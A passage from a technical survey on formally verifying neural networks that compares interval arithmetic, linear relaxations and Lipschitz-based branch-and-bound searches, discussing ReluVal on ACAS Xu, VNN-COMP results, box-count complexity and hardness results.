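Bisection helps a great deal with this function. On the half from 0 to 0.5, three of the four units are off, and both plain intervals and the relaxation give the exact minimum, 0. On the same half, the centre bound still gives 0.25 − 19 · 0.25 = −4.5 if it uses 19, the best constant for the whole interval.

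### One network under every bound

The network

w(x) = ReLU(10x + 20) − ReLU(9x + 20)

shows the differences more sharply. For x between −1 and 1, both units stay positive, so w(x) = x and the minimum is −1. The next table gives each method's lower bound for the whole interval, and the number of equal pieces it needs to prove that w is at least −1.5.

| Method | Constant K | Lower bound, one piece | Pieces needed |
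|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | | −19 | 36 |
| Centre bound, norm product | 19.03 | −19.03 | 37 |
| Centre bound, LipSDP without local slopes | 10 | −10 | 18 |
| Centre bound, best global constant | 9 | −9 | 16 |
| Centre bound, local constant | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Symbolic intervals or linear relaxation | | −1 | 1 |

Plain interval arithmetic subtracts 29, the highest value of the second unit, from 10, the lowest value of the first. The norm product is √181 · √2, or about 19.03. Neither method accounts for how the two units rise together and almost cancel.

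The best global constant is 9 because, between x = −2.22 and x = −2, only the second unit is on and w falls with slope −9. LipSDP allows each unit any slope between 0 and 1, including the combination in which only the first unit is on. That combination never occurs, but because LipSDP allows it, LipSDP cannot prove a constant below 10. It can prove 10 because, with ρ = 100 and the weights 2 and 20/9, its expression equals (10d − v₁ − v₂)² + (2/9)v₂², which is never negative. ReachLipBnB uses a local version, which first finds that both units stay on and then returns 1.

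The piece at the left end is the hardest, because w is lowest there. With N pieces, plain intervals give it the bound −1 − 18/N, and the centre bound gives −1 − (K − 1)/N. Setting each bound equal to −1.5 and solving for N gives the last column. A program that bisects only where necessary can finish the plain interval proof with 21 boxes instead of 36, although it bounds 41 boxes in total.

On the wider interval from −3 to 1, both units can switch off and no method is exact. The true minimum is −2, at x = −2. The relaxation gives a lower bound of −7.25 with its best α. The centre bound gives −19 with the best Lipschitz constant and −21 with the LipSDP constant, and plain intervals give −29.

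### ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for left and right turns of different strength. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. One of the standard properties is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

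ReluVal checks such a property with the usual branch-and-bound loop. It bounds each box with symbolic intervals and, if the bounds do not settle the property, tests whether the midpoint is a counterexample before cutting the box in half.

The program uses interval arithmetic to bound the output's slope with respect to each input, then cuts the input with the largest product of steepest possible slope and interval width. The printed algorithm, however, uses only the upper end of each slope interval, which would underrate an input with a steep negative slope. This could slow the search but could not make it unsound. If the slope with respect to some input keeps the same sign over the whole box, the output's extreme values occur at the ends of that input's interval, so the program checks only those two ends.

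Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting makes the bounds as accurate as desired. Cutting every input's interval into N parts leaves an error of at most 2L/N times the width of the original box. Here L bounds the ratio of the computed output interval's width to the input box's width, and it can far exceed the network's own Lipschitz constant. In the worked example L is 19, while the network's constant on the region is 1. A low Lipschitz constant therefore need not bring the faster convergence that they expect. The printed formula for the refined bound joins only the N boxes along the region's diagonal, but with d inputs a proof needs all Nᵈ boxes.

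The main results compare ReluVal with the solver Reluplex.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 s | 14,603 s |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 s | 442 s |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 s | 0.1 s |

The paper reports an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex. Across all 15 properties tested, the median speed-up is 107 times, but the total time falls only by a factor of about 8.5 because property 2 accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's total. Reluplex ran out of time on four properties, so the true factors are larger. Part of the gain comes from parallel hardware, since separate boxes can be processed on separate cores.

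In tests of the individual components, replacing plain intervals with symbolic intervals, which give tighter bounds, cut the average number of successive bisections by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The running time fell much more because each additional level of bisection can double the number of boxes.

Exhaustive splitting also found violations that a standard attack missed. ReluVal found a counterexample in each of 40 cases where a property fails. The attack, which follows gradients from random starting points, found one in 24 of those cases with 50 starting points and in 6 with 10 starting points.

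ReluVal can handle many inputs if the box is small enough to need little splitting. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, it proved that the label cannot change for 956 out of 1,000 images when every pixel varies by up to 1, presumably on a scale of 255. When pixels could vary by up to 2, the number of images fell to 721, and it dropped quickly towards zero for larger changes.

The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding cannot make a bound too tight. Reluplex, which lacked this protection, reported false counterexamples on two networks. When the program computes plain intervals in the same order and precision as the network, outward rounding also covers the network's own rounding. Symbolic equations lose this coverage. For example, in the network that adds 8,388,608 and then subtracts it, the two operations cancel in the equations, which therefore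 omit the network's rounding.

### From ReluVal to current verifiers

Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, replaces the constant bounds at uncertain ReLUs with a linear relaxation. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Neurify is on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. For example, the time for property 5 fell from 217 to 21 seconds.

Current tools keep this combination and run it on GPUs. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN can split the input box and compute linear bounds for many of the resulting boxes at once. It can cut the longest side, as ReachLipBnB does, or estimate which cut would improve the bound most. For networks with many inputs, it usually splits on ReLU units instead. *Closing the Loop* points out that fixing a unit as on or off may not alone tighten the linear bounds, because ordinary propagation cannot carry that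 condition to other units. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to multipliers that build these conditions into the bound. Splitting the input does not require these multipliers, because a smaller box narrows the intervals directly.

A linear bound can also shrink a box without splitting it. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a box where no violation is possible. For the line with a dip, on the half from 0.5 to 1, suppose the claim is that w stays above −0.5. With α = 0, the relaxation gives w(x) ≥ 7.2 − 13.4x, so a violation needs x to be at least 0.575. With α = 1, it gives w(x) ≥ 22.6x − 21.6, so a violation needs x to be at most 0.934. The program can then compute tighter bounds on the interval from 0.575 to 0.934. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses linear constraints to tighten the stored bounds on hidden units, because a full propagation at every step takes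 a lot of computation on large networks.

A centre bound can also exclude points. In this example, one evaluation at 0.75 with K = 19 excludes all points within 0.018 of 0.75. But these points are in the middle of the box, so the box does not shrink.

Other verifiers represent the set of possible values with shapes more flexible than intervals. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are sheared and projected boxes that can record how units vary together, and both can split the input. The tool nnenum passes star sets, which are regions described by linear constraints, through the network. It divides these sets where a ReLU switches on or off, rather than bisecting boxes, so the network is linear on each resulting polyhedron.

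### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams took part with 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions a bound computed from a Lipschitz constant.

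Several of the benchmarks have few enough inputs for a Lipschitz search to be plausible. The table shows how many questions each tool answered correctly, by proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Questions | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 14 |
| Safety certificates for control | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
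| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 183 |
| Image generator | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |

Vibecheck, which came second overall, combines several kinds of bound. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools, since three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds per question. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 questions in the results, which appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. ReluVal took an average of 325 seconds per network for that property, but PyRAT ran on much newer hardware, which accounts for part of the difference.

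Two weaker entries show separately what splitting and tight bounds contribute. Agate combines plain intervals with input bisection, and it proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. SuperSimple computes a linear relaxation with optimised slopes but never splits, and it proved 54. On these networks, then, loose bounds with bisection did better than tight bounds without it. The leading tools, which have both, proved all 139. Agate was also slow where it succeeded: on three questions for which the results list both times, it took 38 to 97 seconds and alpha-beta-CROWN about 1.6. (A bug invalidated Agate's counterexamples and ruined its score, but this does not affect the count of proofs.)

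The quadrotor benchmark is closest to the problems of Wei and colleagues. It tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases within randomly chosen rings of the state space, for a controlled quadrotor with six state variables. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 68 cases and refuted the other 12, with time limits averaging about half a minute. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the same tool had failed on the decrease condition for five of six systems. The competition networks contain only ReLUs, and a small network replaces the equations of motion, so they avoid the trigonometric functions of a real quadrotor model. Even so, the result suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with software support than with loose bounds.

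One entry, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It samples the outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a property as holding if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. DeepAgn's verdicts are also unsound when it uses an estimated Lipschitz constant. SobolBox reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as holding, with no recorded errors. On the image generator, it received two penalties, apparently because other tools had refuted properties it reported as holding.

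### Cost per box, depth and access to the weights

A centre bound takes one evaluation of the network. Plain intervals take about two, one for the lower ends and one for the upper. Symbolic intervals with n inputs need two equations with n + 1 coefficients for every unit, which for ACAS Xu is about as much arithmetic as 12 evaluations. By a rough count of multiplications, a relaxation that works backwards from every hidden unit to the inputs takes as much work as 200 evaluations to recompute all the bounds for one box of an ACAS Xu network.

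A Lipschitz search could therefore process about 200 boxes in the time a relaxation takes for one, if the hardware performed both kinds of arithmetic equally efficiently. With five inputs, that advantage disappears if the relaxation can use boxes three times as wide, because each one covers 3⁵ = 243 of the smaller boxes. It also disappears if many units are stable on small boxes, where the relaxation becomes exact but the centre bound does not.

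Depth loosens plain interval bounds as well as the norm product, and sometimes it loosens the intervals more. For example, if a rotation layer has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and its inputs lie between −1 and 1, each output ranges from −1.4 to 1.4. After ten such layers, with biases that keep all the ReLUs on, plain intervals give a deviation bound of about 29 in each direction. The Lipschitz bound is only √2, about 1.41, because every layer has Lipschitz constant 1. A Lipschitz bound can therefore be far tighter than plain intervals for networks with orthogonal layers, such as those with a built-in Lipschitz limit. Symbolic intervals and relaxations are exact in this example because every unit is stable.

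Lipschitz methods need only a bound on the slope of each activation function, whereas a relaxation needs valid linear bounds for every kind of nonlinear operation over every interval of inputs. ReluVal supports only piecewise linear activations, and alpha-beta-CROWN had to be extended separately to handle trigonometric functions and products.

All methods that pass boxes through the layers need the network's weights. Certifying a Lipschitz constant also requires the weights, unless the network's designer guarantees a constant through the architecture. In that case, anyone who can query the network can run a sound search without seeing the weights.

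### Few direct measurements

Few published timings compare the two approaches on equal terms. The clearest comparison is Entesari and colleagues' test on the double integrator, where ReachLipBnB and Reach-LP took about the same time. In that test, Reach-LP used CROWN, the relaxation on which alpha-beta-CROWN builds, and a splitting rule guided by samples, so the test compares a centre bound with bisection by linear relaxation. However, it covers only two inputs and a small network, and Reach-LP was far faster on the six-variable quadrotor.

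There seems to be no such comparison for ACAS Xu, because Ruan and colleagues took the running times of DeepGO's competitors from an earlier paper. A useful test would run a centre-bound search with a certified constant on the 139 properties that hold, using the same machine and the same 116-second limit as the relaxation-based tools. Agate's 85 proofs would be a natural baseline, since plain intervals and the norm product lose accuracy for similar reasons.

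### Interval bounds on the gradient give a local constant

ReluVal's slope intervals already contain a Lipschitz constant for each box. Each ReLU gets the same slope limits as in the local version of LipSDP. Starting at the output, the program multiplies these slope intervals by the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The result is an interval for the output's slope with respect to each input, valid everywhere in the box. If Gᵢ is the largest absolute value in the interval for input i, then

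K = √(G₁² + … + Gₙ²)

is a certified local constant. For the network in the worked example, both ReLUs have slope 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, so the slope is 10 − 9 = 1 and K = 1.

The individual limits give an even better bound than K does:

w(x) ≥ w(c) − (G₁v₁ + … + Gₙvₙ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in brackets is at most K‖v‖, so this bound is at least as high as the centre bound with the same K. Computing it takes only a few evaluations per box and no semidefinite program, because one forward interval pass finds the signs and one backward pass combines the slopes.

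The line with a dip shows how these constants change as the boxes shrink.

| Box | Slope interval | Local constant | Best constant on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −35 to 37 | 37 | 19 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −17 to 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −35 to 19 | 35 | 19 |

On the whole interval, the computed constant is almost twice the best one, because interval arithmetic again treats the units as independent. It is still well below the norm product of 88. The constant is exact on any box that contains at most one kink.

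ReluVal computes slope intervals for every box but uses them only to choose the cut and to find inputs with a slope of constant sign. Wei and colleagues' program for the robot arm uses interval bounds on the derivatives in the lower bound itself. Either this gradient bound or the plain interval bound can be tighter, depending on the problem. On the V, the slope lies between −2 and 2, so the gradient bound is 0 − 2 · 0.5 = −1, while plain intervals give the exact minimum, 0. In the worked example, the gradient bound is −1, which is exact, while plain intervals give −19. Since both bounds are valid, a program can compute both for each box and keep the higher one.

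## How the constant and the number of inputs set the cost

The Lipschitz searches described so far let at most about eight inputs vary at once. A short calculation of how many boxes the centre bound needs shows why.

### Counting the boxes

Let the region be a unit cube with n inputs, let K be a valid Lipschitz constant, and suppose w is at least m everywhere, where m is positive. The program has to prove that w stays above 0. If it cuts every side into N equal parts, each box has a half diagonal of √n/(2N), so each centre bound is at least m − K√n/(2N). This is positive once N exceeds K√n/(2m), which takes about

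(K√n / (2m))ⁿ

boxes. The next table uses m = 0.5.

| Inputs | Boxes, K = 10 | Boxes, K = 20 | Nested search, K = 10 | Least possible, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 127 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.56 million | 2.56 million | 32,000 |
| 6 | 2.16 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁹ |

N has to be a whole number, so the true counts are slightly higher, for example 225 instead of 200. At ten million evaluations a second, the proof for six inputs takes 22 seconds with K = 10 and 23 minutes with K = 20. For eight inputs, it takes 11 hours with K = 10 and four months with K = 20. Doubling K or halving the margin multiplies the count by 2ⁿ.

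For n inputs, nested search with k evaluations at each level needs kⁿ evaluations in total. Each level loses part of the margin m between its evaluated points, and these losses add up, so k also grows with n. The number of evaluations is smallest when every level loses m/n. Each one-dimensional search then needs about nK/(2m) intervals, where K is the Lipschitz constant, so the total is about (nK/(2m))ⁿ.

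The last column gives a lower bound on the number of evaluations for any search that knows only K and the values it has evaluated. If w equals 0.5 everywhere, one evaluation proves that w is positive no farther than m/K = 0.05 away, because a function with the same constant could fall to 0 just beyond that distance. Balls of this radius around the evaluated points must cover the cube, so the search needs at least 1 divided by the volume of one ball. With eight inputs, better placement could reduce the number of evaluations by at most a factor of 65, which would still leave more than six billion.

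Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for GeoRobust. After T rounds, the best value found is less than K · (T + 1)^(−1/n) above the true minimum, where K is the Lipschitz constant after the n parameters are rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Reaching an error of ε can therefore take on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ rounds. In the test with four parameters, GeoRobust used 1,295 evaluations on average. Even if each evaluation had been a separate round, the theorem would guarantee only an error below K/6.

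### What pruning saves

Equal boxes are wasteful when w is low in only part of the region. Where w is five times as high, boxes can be five times as wide, so covering the same volume takes 5ⁿ times fewer boxes. With six inputs, if w is 0.5 in 1% of the cube and 2.5 in the rest, varying the box size reduces the count from 216 million to about 2.2 million, and nearly all of those boxes lie in the 1%.

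The integral formula that Bachoc and colleagues extended to several inputs makes this general. For branch and bound with one evaluation per box, the number of evaluations is at most a constant times

∫ dx / (w(x) − min w + ε)ⁿ

over the region. Take the pyramid with n inputs, where w is the largest of the numbers |2xᵢ − 1|, and ε = 0.01. The integral is about 7 for two inputs and 14 for six. For a flat function it is 10⁴ and 10¹².

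The constant in front of the integral also depends on n and K, sometimes steeply. Suppose that w rises from its minimum with slope a in every direction and that the program has already found the minimum. A box with half diagonal r is then kept only if its centre lies within Kr/a of the lowest point. The number of boxes of that size in a ball of that radius does not depend on r, and is roughly (K/a)ⁿ times 1.6 for two inputs, 5 for four, 17 for six and 65 for eight. Each halving of the box size adds the same number of boxes, so a finer tolerance adds little work. A loose constant still adds a lot, since with K = 2a and six inputs the program keeps about 1,100 boxes of each size. Even the best constant can be many times a, because the steepest part of the network may be far from the minimum.

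Bouttier and colleagues reach similar conclusions for the Piyavskii–Shubert method, which uses cones instead of boxes. If the value at an evaluated point is Δ above the minimum, every later point is more than Δ/K away from it, so the method samples high regions sparsely. The number of evaluations then depends on the shape of w near its minimum:

- if w rises linearly in every direction, it grows with the logarithm of 1/ε;
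- if w is a smooth bowl, it grows as (1/ε)^(n/2);
- if w is flat, it grows as (1/ε)ⁿ.

With six inputs, making the tolerance ten times finer multiplies the number of branches by up to 1,000 for a bowl-shaped function and up to a million for a flat one. ReachLipBnB's results on the double integrator, which has two inputs and a ReLU controller, look closest to the linear case. The first tenfold cut in the tolerance added 3,200 branches to the initial 1,100, and the second added 4,500. For a flat function with two inputs, each cut would have multiplied the number of branches by up to 100.

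Bouttier and colleagues' limit also contains the factor (1 + 28K/K*)ⁿ, where K* is the best constant. The factor disappears if K equals K* exactly, so they suggest that the problem may be suddenly harder when the constant is only nearly exact. But the number of surviving boxes calculated above changes smoothly with K, so the jump may come from the proof technique.

Using cones instead of boxes would not remove the exponential growth. Bachoc and colleagues note that the cone method's running time after k evaluations probably grows as a power of k, with an exponent proportional to n, while the box method's running time grows only as k log k.

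Pruning saves no evaluations on a flat function because no box has a higher value than any other. Ruling out a hidden dip therefore takes on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ evaluations. This case matters for networks because a ReLU network is constant wherever its hidden units are all off, and a classifier's probabilities barely change where it is very confident. If the constant value is far above the safety limit, large boxes are still enough to prove safety, but closing the gap to a small ε takes many evaluations.

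### How loose the constants are

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* cites earlier experiments in which the norm product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰, and explains several causes.

The norm product can overestimate the Lipschitz constant because some units never switch on. The network ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) always returns 0, but its norm product is a million. The norm product also ignores biases, as does LipSDP when it uses the same slope limits for every unit. Biases determine where each unit switches on, and therefore whether the steep parts of different units coincide or cancel. A bound that ignores them has to hold for the worst possible biases. For one hidden layer, this alone can make the norm product too large by a factor proportional to the number of units, and these factors can multiply from layer to layer.

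A third cause is poor scaling of the weights, which is easy to correct. Dividing the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, changes the matrix norms but not the function. For the line with a narrow dip, the best scaling lowers the norm product from 88 to 73, still well above the best constant of 19. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 units, the paper's optimizer lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, which replaces LipSDP's large matrix problem with a sequence of small ones, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. Better scaling therefore accounts for more than half of ECLipsE's advantage over the original norm product on this network.

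Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) report the most extreme measurement in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which tests randomly generated networks with five inputs. One network had 30 layers of 128 units, a norm product of 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and a gradient of length 0.0015 at the centre of the test region. The gradient length at one point is only a lower limit on the best constant, but the certified local constants on small balls around the centre came close to it. The norm product was therefore too large there by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³. This ratio may not be typical, because training might make a network much steeper than random weights do.

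For each ratio, the last two columns show how many times more equal boxes a network with two or six inputs would need if its constant were loose by that factor.

| Norm product compared with | Ratio | More boxes, 2 inputs | More boxes, 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE, digit classifier | 1.5 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Local constants, digit classifier trained for small gradients | about 6 | 38 | 54,000 |
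| Low end of the earlier reports | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| Gradient at the centre, random 30-layer network | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10⁷⁹ |

In the second row, Xu and Sivaranjani measured the effect by the radius of the region in which the label provably cannot change. With local constants, that radius was 6.14 times as large on average.

A norm product 100 times the best constant is enough to limit the search to two or three inputs. Suppose the best constant is 10, the norm product is 1,000 and the margin is 0.5. Using the norm product, the program needs 2 million boxes for two inputs, 5.2 billion for three and 1.6 × 10¹³ for four. At ten million evaluations a second, these take 0.2 seconds, 9 minutes and 19 days respectively.

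Tighter constants take more computation. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding the best constant is NP-hard. They also proposed SeqLip, which bounds neighbouring weight matrices together, over all the slopes that the units between them can have. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, SeqLip gave no result within ten minutes even for a network with 5 layers of 40 units. LipSDP was among the tightest methods, and Syed and Hu call its bounds the least conservative of those with a polynomial-time guarantee.

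Recent estimators mainly reduce the computation LipSDP needs. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's exact optimum by rewriting the task as an eigenvalue problem. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than LipSDP without also using information about the input region.

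Exact methods close the remaining gap for small networks. LipMIP uses binary variables and, as Luo and colleagues note, is exact for ReLU networks on bounded regions. *ExLipBaB*, a generalisation of LipBaB, can also stop early and return lower and upper bounds on the constant, and the upper bound is valid for a search. An exact constant may still not be worth computing, because a program that has visited every linear piece of the network to find the steepest could have computed the minimum of w on each piece by linear programming, making a Lipschitz search unnecessary.

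### Does every method face the exponent?

The NP-hardness proof for verification uses one network input per variable of a logical formula, so larger formulas need more inputs. The proof leaves open whether a method could be efficient when the number of inputs n is small and fixed, for example by running in time 2ⁿ times the square of the network's size. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, rule out such a method under standard assumptions.

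Froese and colleagues consider whether a ReLU network with n inputs ever gives a positive output. The obvious method checks every linear piece, and a network with L layers and at most h units in each hidden layer has at most on the order of h^((L−1)n) pieces. They translate a graph problem into this question for a network with a single hidden layer. The graph problem is to decide whether a graph has k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other, and the number of network inputs is proportional to k. If an algorithm could answer the network question in time f(n) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any function f, it would also solve the graph problem far faster than researchers believe possible.

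A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, gives a more precise limit. It states that the running time of any 3-SAT algorithm grows at least exponentially in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent of h must grow in proportion to n, so checking all the pieces is essentially optimal in the worst case. Approximating the maximum to within any fixed factor is just as hard.

The hardness result concerns the number of hidden units, whereas the box count depends on K√n/(2m) raised to the power n. The number of units affects the box count only through K, though it also affects the time per evaluation. If K/m stayed below a fixed limit on a given box, the running time of the centre-bound search would be a function of n times a polynomial in the network's size, which the hardness result rules out. K/m must therefore grow with the number of units in the hard networks.

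Froese and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard even for a single input if the number of layers can grow. K can grow exponentially with depth, as in networks built from copies of the V-shaped function |2x − 1|. This function maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so feeding its output back in gives a zigzag with slope 4, and each further copy doubles the slope. After 30 copies, the best constant is over a billion, and a sawtooth search would have to examine hundreds of millions of teeth.

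Computing the Lipschitz constant is hard in the same way, and so is approximating it to within a fixed factor when the network has two or more hidden layers. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues give a randomised approximation algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the network's size when the number of inputs is fixed.

If the hypothesis holds, the exponent must grow with the number of inputs on the worst networks for every verifier, including those based on linear relaxations. For a method that uses only K and evaluations, the flat function shows the same without any hypothesis. Neither result shows that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The leading verifiers could prove every ACAS Xu property that holds, on networks with five inputs, because they use the weights to bound each box. A single constant K discards that information.

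### Problems close to the decision boundary

The margin m affects the count as much as K does, but benchmark results rarely show how small m is. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test problems with a controlled margin. They used a mixed-integer program to find the exact radius r at which a ReLU classifier's label can change when every input can move by up to r. They then ran verifiers at slightly smaller radii, for which the label provably cannot change.

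At 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, NeuralSAT solved 27 out of 31 problems of this kind, nnenum solved 24, and alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT solved 19 each. Tests just outside the exact radius also exposed a bug that made one popular verifier classify unsafe cases as safe. The developers have since fixed it.

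None of the five is a Lipschitz search, but the number of boxes the centre bound would need on these problems can be calculated. Some point at the exact radius has a margin of 0. Moving it one thousandth of the way to the centre, a distance of at most 0.001r√n, brings it inside the tested box. The lowest margin in the box is therefore at most K times that distance. K and √n cancel in the box count, so the bound needs at least 999ⁿ equal boxes, which is about a million for two inputs and 10¹⁵ for five.

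Pruning could greatly reduce the number of boxes. If the margin rises steeply in every direction from the worst point, only boxes near that point have to become small, and ten halvings make them small enough. With six inputs and a constant close to the slope at that point, the program would keep a few hundred boxes. If the margin stays low over a wide area, the count remains close to what it would be without pruning. Rounding errors also matter more at such small margins.

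Another family of test problems suits Lipschitz methods well. Troxell and colleagues built 50 convolutional networks from blocks that shrink the difference between any two inputs. They proved each network robust by multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz constants and comparing the product with the margin at the centre. This amounts to a centre bound with a single evaluation. All five verifiers solved all 50 problems, but their average times ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

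### Ways to lower the count

Xu and Sivaranjani's method estimates local Lipschitz constants. Like the local version of LipSDP, it finds limits on each unit's slope that hold only on part of the input region, here a ball around a chosen input. It works forward through the layers, using the limits already found to narrow those of the next layer. The calculation therefore depends on the biases again, because they help determine the values at the centre of the ball. The running time grows only linearly with depth, and the fastest version uses a formula at each layer instead of a solver.

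For six inputs, a constant ten times smaller means a million times fewer boxes, so spending far more time on each box can reduce the total time. But the constants may fall only once the boxes are small. On the random network with 30 layers, the most accurate version's constant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. Covering a five-dimensional unit cube with boxes that fit inside balls of that radius takes about 17 million boxes. For the faster version that also uses a solver, the sharp drop came at 1/125, which would require about 50 billion boxes. Both constants had already fallen at larger radii, though, so pruning might remove many boxes earlier.

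Replacing the pixels of an image with a rotation angle as the input reduces the exponent in the number of boxes, but the proof then covers only rotations of that image. A network may also depend strongly on only a few of its inputs, but the centre bound cannot exploit this because K limits the slope equally in all directions. For example, the function w(x) = 0.5 + 10x₁ on a unit cube with six inputs ignores five of them, yet the centre bound has to split all six near x₁ = 0, which takes hundreds of thousands of boxes. The gradient bound from interval arithmetic limits the slope separately for each input, so it proves that w is positive with one box, where its lower bound is 5.5 − 10 · 0.5 = 0.5.

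Troxell and colleagues measure this kind of concentration by the average of

(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

over sampled gradients g. The result is 1 if w depends on one input and n if it depends equally on all of them. When this number was small, verifiers rarely timed out more often just because many units could switch on or off. In one benchmark of image classifiers, it exceeded 1,000 for seven problems that at most two of the five verifiers could solve. On a cube, separate slope limits tighten the loss term of the centre bound by a factor of √(n/d), where d is this number for the gradient in question. The gain is greatest when one input dominates and disappears when all matter equally.

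The space-filling curves in Vood and H²V avoid nested searches, but the number of points needed is still exponential in n. If w is m everywhere and changes by at most H times the nth root of the distance along the curve, the proof needs about ½(H/m)ⁿ points. The limits in the last column of the first table apply to any curve, because every point on it is also in the cube.

For smooth networks, the gradient bound used for Lyapunov functions also slows the growth in worst-case computation as the tolerance shrinks. With eight inputs, the computation grows about as fast as it does for the centre bound with four.
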